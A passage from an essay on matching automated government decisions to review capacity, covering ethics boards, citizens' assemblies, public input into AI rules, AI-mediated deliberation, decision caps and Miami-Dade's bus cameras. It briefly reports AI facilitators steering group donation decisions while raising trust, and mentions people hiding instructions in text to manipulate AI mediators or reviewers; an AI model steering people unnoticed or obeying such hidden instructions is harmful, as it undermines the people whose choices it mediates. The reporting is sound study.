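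Sunset clauses use up a legislature's time. If 100 laws each expired after five years, the legislature would have to reconsider an average of 20 a year. Claimants could also lose protections, such as a right to appeal, because the legislature was too busy to renew them.

### Ethics boards

An ethics board can oversee many more projects by deciding which kinds need review than by reviewing each one. American rules on research with human subjects already work this way. Some low-risk studies are exempt, and a single experienced member can approve certain others without a full board meeting. Since 2020, most federally funded studies run across several American institutions have also needed approval from only one board instead of one at each site.

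Suppose the invented agency changes its model 200 times a year and its ethics board can review 20 of those changes. The board could exempt from review any change that alters very few outcomes when tested on 10,000 old files. If that left 15 changes to review, adding random checks of three exempted ones would raise the average wait from 2.4 months to six, as in the earlier queueing table, unless the board did those checks only when nothing else was waiting. Without any checks, the board would never learn that an exempted change had badly hurt the few people it affected.

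Published data are too incomplete to show whether real ethics boards keep up. American research ethics boards must register with the government but don't have to report how long their reviews take. The congressional watchdog GAO found that independent boards, which are mostly commercial, increased their share of reviews of experimental drug research from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. These boards add capacity, but they take payment from the organisations whose research they review.

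Companies that review their own uses of AI disclose even less. Microsoft, a partial exception, said in its 2024 transparency report that its "sensitive uses" programme had received more than 900 submissions since 2019, almost 300 of them in 2023, but did not say how long the reviews took. Without turnaround times or the share of projects refused, outsiders can't tell whether a board reviews projects carefully or approves everything.

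A board's answer also matters only if the company accepts it. In 2022 the AI ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers, voted 8 to 4 against a trial of Taser-equipped drones. Weeks later, Axon announced that it was developing such drones for use against school shooters. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project.

### The French climate convention

The French government asked the Citizens' Convention for the Climate, a citizens' assembly, how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". The organisers telephoned randomly generated numbers and chose 150 people who roughly matched the population by sex, age, education, occupation and region. The members met for seven three-day sessions between October 2019 and June 2020, heard from experts, and produced 149 proposals. The convention cost about €5.4 million.

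President Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without a filter", then rejected three and said the rest would go forward. Ministers and parliament weakened many of them. For example, the members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the 2021 climate law set the limit at two and a half. When the members met again to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

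Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 had a clearer effect on one of its questions, whether to change the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. It had 99 members chosen at random and a judge as chair. After five weekends on the subject, 64% of the members who voted favoured allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. In a referendum in May 2018, 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban.

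The Irish question was narrow, and a referendum provided a direct way to act on the answer. The French members had to design policies for a whole economy, which let ministers accept only part of any of the 149 proposals and still claim progress. An assembly on the invented agency would therefore do better to choose r, the relative badness of the two mistakes, than to write a complete policy on automated benefits. Parliament could commit in advance to a public vote on the result. Choosing r once every few years would also take much less work than reconvening for each new version of the model.

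### Public input into rules for AI

AI companies have tried to consult the public much more quickly. In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. A small model trained on the public constitution did about as well on language and maths tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias.

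OpenAI went further and tried to change the rules it actually used. For its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each and explained their choices. An AI model also ranked the replies according to the company's published specification, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

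The 80% figure may make the specification look better than it is. OpenAI acknowledges that its ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the rules. Its rankings might have matched many participants' views even if the specification had been badly written.

OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes. For some of these, they used an automated system that could process far more responses than they could read. In one conversation, a researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated system missed. The company then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask the participants whether the final wording reflected their views.

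This was closer to a survey than an assembly. Participants judged replies separately, without discussing them or weighing one principle against another, and OpenAI says more deliberation is needed before it makes more consequential changes. A company could reasonably use such a survey to find unclear rules, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that the public had agreed to them.

### Deliberating faster with AI

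AI can also help people deliberate with one another. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind described a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each write an opinion, and the AI drafts statements that it predicts the group will support. The members rank the drafts and criticise the top-ranked one, and the AI revises it.

British participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the groups ended up less divided and that the revised statements gave extra weight to minority views. The 56% preference is modest, but the reduced division suggests that some people changed their minds. Cheaper mediation may be the greater benefit, since few groups can afford a professional mediator.

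*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* describes Israeli-Palestinian peace dialogues in which AI cut deliberation from months to hours, with 84% to 96% agreement on statements such as a call for an immediate ceasefire and the release of hostages. But people who join a peace dialogue may already have agreed with such statements, so the result doesn't show that they learned anything or changed their minds. Participants might also manipulate an AI mediator by hiding instructions in what they write, as some academics have already tried with AI reviewers of their papers.

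Newer experiments are less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided a real donation budget of $7,200 among charities, with five minutes for each discussion. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having one, mainly because they felt more included. The transcripts showed no improvement in how equally people took part.

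The facilitators also moved the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. On a €10 million public budget, a shift that large would redirect €550,000. Participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions that produced the shift. Parisi and colleagues looked for this effect only in an exploratory analysis, and five minutes is very short, so a longer assembly might resist such steering better. The result is still a good reason to run a few groups without AI and compare their decisions before relying on an AI facilitator.

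AI may be more useful before a discussion begins. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants thought through their views with an AI before joining a group. At that stage, 30.1% of them changed how strongly they agreed with a policy, compared with 23.0% of those who did a static exercise and 17.4% of a control group. By the end of the group discussion, average opinion had moved by a similar amount in all three conditions, so the AI doesn't seem to have pushed people in a particular direction. But we can't tell from the average whether their views were better informed.

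*Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI has made the mediator faster, but participants still have to do the reading and thinking. It explores having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. Such representatives could debate thousands of questions overnight, but people would learn nothing from a debate they didn't follow, and their representatives' positions could change without their own views changing. A representative could reasonably report someone's existing view on an unimportant question, but many people have no settled view on questions such as how bad a wrongful refusal is.

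Faster discussion can't solve the separate problem of consent. The 150 members of the French citizens' assembly could not consent for the rest of the country, however long they talked, and neither could 1,000 people ranking chatbot replies. In Ireland, voters gave that consent in a referendum, and in most countries an elected parliament has to give it.

Shorter meetings would also save less time than the experiments suggest. The French convention's members met for 21 days, but the climate law came 688 days after their first session. Halving their meeting time would have brought the law forward by about ten days.

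## Slowing automated decisions to match the capacity for review

If courts, boards and assemblies can't speed up enough, a government can slow the software instead. Under this proposal, an automated system decides no faster than a review body can hear the resulting challenges. If people contest a share q of decisions, and the review body can decide μ cases a year and aims for a utilisation of ρ, the most decisions the system may make in a year is:

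D = ρμ/q

At the invented agency, people contest 3% of decisions and the tribunal can decide 20,000 cases a year, so it can keep up with at most about 667,000 decisions a year instead of a million. Running the tribunal at 85% of capacity lowers the limit to about 567,000. This leaves 3,000 spare hearings a year, enough to absorb a burst of challenges caused by one fault, but an old backlog of 30,000 cases would take ten years to clear at that rate.

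A fixed limit can also go out of date. If AI-written submissions made every case take 25% longer, as in the earlier example, the tribunal could decide only 16,000 cases a year, so it could keep up with only about 533,000 automated decisions.

### Costs that move to the appeals process

Susser (2022) argues in *Decision Time* that a fast system may save less than it seems to. Where people can have decisions reviewed, speeding up the first decision may simply shift the burden of mistakes to the appeals process, an effect Susser calls displacement. Social media companies automated moderation and accepted the errors for some time, but users eventually demanded a way to contest them, and the companies had to build slow, complex appeals systems.

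At the invented agency, caseworkers who spent 15 minutes on each decision would need 250,000 hours a year. The model saves that time, but hearing all 30,000 challenges at four hours each would take 120,000 hours. Some of those challenges would have arisen anyway, because people also contest caseworkers' decisions. The agency's net saving therefore depends on how many extra challenges the model causes, and the model's running costs don't include that figure.

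Susser also separates how long a decision takes from when and how often a system makes it. Later posts may show that an apparent death threat was a joke between friends. A yearly cap wouldn't help with that, because the software could still judge each post within a second instead of waiting for the later ones. Susser doesn't think speed is always bad, and notes that criminal defendants have a right to a speedy trial while legislatures are supposed to be slow.

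### Flow-by-Flow

*Flow-by-Flow* expresses the limit in hours of work:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of items that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each item needs, and C is the reviewer time available. If every item takes the same time, the constraint is that utilisation, VL/C, must be at or below 1. This is an uncalibrated hypothesis that its author, Hiroki Naito, has tested only in simulation.

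Naito designed the scheme for institutions such as patent offices and journals, where AI lets people submit more and longer documents. The scheme limits how many items each person can submit and scores each submission on features that a computer can count, such as pages and references. To calculate the score, it divides each count by a typical past value, treats any ratio below 1 as 1, and multiplies the ratios. With equal weights, a submission with twice the usual number of pages, claims and references scores 8.

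High-scoring submissions have to take a slower route. Naito's example is waiting several hours at an office that checks the person's identity, though Naito doesn't recommend this as it stands because it would be hardest on disabled people and those who live far away. Reviewers work only a fixed number of hours, so they never have to rush, but the queue can still grow.

The argument for limiting volume is that extra capacity delays overload only briefly when the load keeps compounding. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years. In a simulation with 100,000 sets of assumed values, hiring and better tools alone typically failed in the fifth year, and the full scheme in the eighth. If people learned to get around the score within about six years, the scheme did better in fewer than half of the runs.

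These limits apply to the people who submit material, so a benefits tribunal that adopted them would restrict claimants' access. An agency that limits its own decisions avoids that problem and could still borrow the idea of counting hours. If people contest two kinds of refusal equally often, but hearings take eight hours for one kind and two for the other, each refusal of the first kind should use four times as much of the agency's allowance.

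### Staged roll-out and automatic suspension

An agency can't calculate a cap for a new system until it knows how many decisions people will contest. It could stage the roll-out, giving the model 10% of claims for the first year. If people contested 3% of those decisions, the tribunal would receive 3,000 challenges, and the agency would expand the model's share only after the tribunal had decided most of them. The first claimants would bear mistakes that later ones avoid, so choosing them at random would be fairer than starting in one poor district.

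An automatic suspension rule stops the system if reversals pass a threshold. The invented agency normally loses 40% of the challenges that the tribunal hears. Suppose the rule suspends the model if the agency loses more than half in any month. The tribunal issues nearly 1,700 rulings a month, so chance alone would almost never trigger the rule. A small board that issued 100 rulings a month would have about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm each year.

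The rule is slow if the tribunal has a backlog. When cases take 18 months, this month's reversals concern decisions the model made 18 months ago, and a new fault could affect people throughout that time. The tribunal could shorten the delay by immediately hearing a random sample of the newest challenges. Legislators could also require an agency to suspend a method after a single ruling that it is unlawful, such as Terry Carney's ruling on Robodebt, unless the agency wins an appeal.

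### Charging for lost challenges

A government could also make the agency pay the tribunal the cost of one hearing each time the agency loses a challenge. If the tribunal heard all 30,000 cases, the agency would lose 12,000 and pay for as many hearings. This would more than cover the tribunal's shortage of 10,000 hearings, although the government would have to fund the first hearings itself.

A charge of that size wouldn't make the agency pay for the full harm it causes. Suppose each wrong decision does $10,000 of harm. Because only 24% of wrong decisions are challenged, the agency would have to pay about $41,700 each time it lost a challenge to average $10,000 per wrong decision. A charge that high would give it a strong reason to discourage appeals or approve doubtful claims. The money would also come from taxpayers, and perhaps from the budget for benefits. A charge makes more sense for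 a contractor that profits from the system.

### Suspensive effect

A rule of suspensive effect determines who bears the delay of a review. Under this rule, a contested decision doesn't take effect until the reviewer has ruled on the challenge.

| Decision | If it takes effect at once | If it waits for the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The agency stops a benefit | The claimant goes without income | The agency keeps paying, even if the claimant is ineligible |
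| A platform removes a post | The poster loses an audience | Anyone the post harms remains exposed |
| A platform rejects a report about a post | The target remains exposed | Nothing changes unless the platform hides the post |

Waiting does less harm on average if:

p × a > (1 − p) × b

Here p is the chance that the challenge succeeds, a is the monthly harm if a wrong decision takes effect, and b is the monthly harm if a right decision doesn't.

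Suppose that wrongly stopping a $1,000 monthly benefit does $3,000 of harm a month, because the family falls behind on rent, and that paying an ineligible person costs $1,000 a month. The agency should then keep paying during the appeal if the claimant has more than a 25% chance of winning. Claimants at the invented agency have a 40% chance, so it should keep paying them. For a post that reveals someone's home address, wrongly hiding it might do $10 of harm, while wrongly leaving it online might do $1,000. The platform should then hide the post during the appeal unless the poster is more than 99% likely to win.

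Suspensive effect can be expensive. If all 18,000 unjustified challenges concerned stopped benefits, each month of waiting would cost the agency $18 million in payments to ineligible people, some of which it might recover. More people would probably appeal to keep their payments going, as the Supreme Court feared in *Mathews*. But the agency would save money by shortening the queue, whereas an agency that stops payments at once can benefit financially from a long queue. Suspensive effect does not help new applicants, who have no payments to continue.

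### School bus cameras in Miami-Dade

A Florida sheriff paused an automated ticketing programme partly because drivers couldn't get their challenges heard. In May 2024 the Miami-Dade school district and the company BusPatrol began using cameras on school buses to catch drivers who illegally passed a stopped bus. Sheriff's deputies were supposed to check the footage, but many drivers received $225 tickets for passing on the other side of a raised median, which is legal.

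State law sent disputes over bus camera tickets to the courts. It provided no money for more judges or hearing officers, according to a court statement in the Miami Herald's *‘Significant errors’: Sheriff suspends Miami school district’s bus camera program*. The county also runs speed cameras near schools, and hearing officers decide challenges to those tickets. Preliminary state figures in FLHSMV's *School Bus and School Zone Camera Summary Report 2025* (2025) show the difference between the two programs.

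| Reporting periods ending June and July 2025 | School bus cameras | Speed cameras |
|---|---:|---:|
| Notices sent | 202,479 | 252,873 |
| Contested | 8,111 | 2,129 |
| Upheld | 0 | 1,598 |
| Dismissed | 0 | 531 |

A suspension rule based on reversals would not have caught this problem, because the challenges weren't reaching a decision. Such a rule should also depend on how many challenges are waiting and for how long.

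In March 2025, the Miami Herald reported that the sheriff's office had put contested tickets on hold, a form of suspensive effect. In April the sheriff suspended the whole programme, citing errors in the tickets and drivers' inability to appeal. It isn't clear that the lack of hearings alone would have led to the suspension.

The pause stopped new tickets but did not help people already waiting. Miami Herald's *Audit* reports that a judge dismissed 5,400 contested violations because of faulty paperwork, and that nobody told the drivers. Miami Herald's *Miami-Dade school board member proposes fix to stalled bus safety camera program* reports that 8,600 challenges remained that October. One board member estimated that hearings would cost the district at least $300,000, or about $35 per challenge. The programme had brought in $19.5 million in its first six months, so the hearings were affordable,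 but board members disagreed about who should pay.

A 2025 state law let school districts appoint hearing officers and gave drivers 60 days to contest a ticket, according to *Implementation of Statutory Revisions to Bus Infraction System* (Espino, 2025). The cameras returned in May 2026, with hearings before the state's administrative judges. Kurrant reports that the sheriff's office confirmed the dismissal of all outstanding citations from the first period. The dismissal ended the backlog without hearings but came too late for drivers who had given up and paid. By about the end of September, the restarted programme had produced more than 27,000 citations, according to the radio station Hits 97.3 (2026).

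The relaunch began with two weeks of warnings instead of fines. This gave drivers time to adjust, but it could not test the new hearings, because nobody had a fine to contest. BusPatrol's pay also changed, from 70% of ticket revenue to $65 per ticket plus a monthly fee for each bus, according to Miami Herald's *Miami-Dade Public Schools relaunching controversial bus camera program*. If one wrong ticket in ten were successfully challenged, wrong tickets would lose BusPatrol money only if it had to pay more than $650 for each successful challenge.

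Hillsborough County, which uses the same company, began similar hearings in September 2025. Judges upheld nearly 90% of the tickets in just over 1,100 hearings, according to BusPatrol data reported by WPTV, a Florida television station. But a driver has sued, arguing that the law requires local hearing officers and that most of these judges work elsewhere. A judge refused to dismiss the case in November 2026 (LaGrone, 2026, *Judge allows Hillsborough school bus camera lawsuit to proceed*). If the driver wins, the county may have to find other people to hear the challenges.

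### Harm from slowing down

A cap on all of the hypothetical agency's decisions would do more harm than the backlog it prevents. If a million people still applied each year and the agency decided 667,000 claims, 333,000 people would have no decision by the end of the first year, to spare 10,000 others a wait for a hearing. A new applicant would then wait six months for a first answer.

The agency could avoid most of that harm by capping only refusals. Suppose it refuses 200,000 people a year and all 30,000 challenges come from them, a contest rate of 15%. The tribunal could keep up with about 133,000 refusals a year, and the model could still approve claims at full speed. The other 67,000 people the model would have refused would still have to wait or have a caseworker decide their claims.

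Giving those claims to caseworkers might not help the tribunal. If the caseworkers refused the same 67,000 people and 15% appealed, the tribunal would still receive 30,000 cases in total. Caseworkers could also make more mistakes than the model. If they took over 333,000 of the agency's decisions and got 8% wrong, compared with the model's 5%, they would make about 10,000 more mistakes a year. They may do better when someone needs to telephone an employer or ask about a missing letter. The agency could test this by randomly assigning some claims to caseworkers and having independent auditors check the results.

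A cap can also encourage an agency to suppress appeals. If the contest rate fell from 3% to 1.5%, the agency could make 1.33 million decisions a year instead of 667,000. Making appeals unpleasant raises the cap much more easily than improving decisions alone, because most challenges concern decisions that were right. The error rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.5% for a million decisions to produce only 20,000 challenges. Lagrone reports in *FL legislature approves bill to fix appeals process over school bus camera* that drivers in Polk County, Florida, who wanted to contest a $225 school bus ticket had to wait until it became a $329 citation.

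A regulator could remove much of this incentive by basing the cap on something the agency doesn't control, such as the contest rate among a random group of claimants to whom the regulator gives a clear notice and free help with appealing. It could also refuse to raise the cap unless outside auditors found fewer mistakes among uncontested decisions. Sending the other claimants confusing letters would then not raise the agency's cap, though it might still save the agency money on hearings.

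Caps work best for decisions that a government can postpone without leaving anyone in need. Slowing Robodebt, for example, would mainly have delayed the collection of money. The same is true of many fines, although people may drive more dangerously if they know enforcement is limited. For benefit applications, where people need an answer to pay their rent, funding more hearings would usually be better than slowing approvals.
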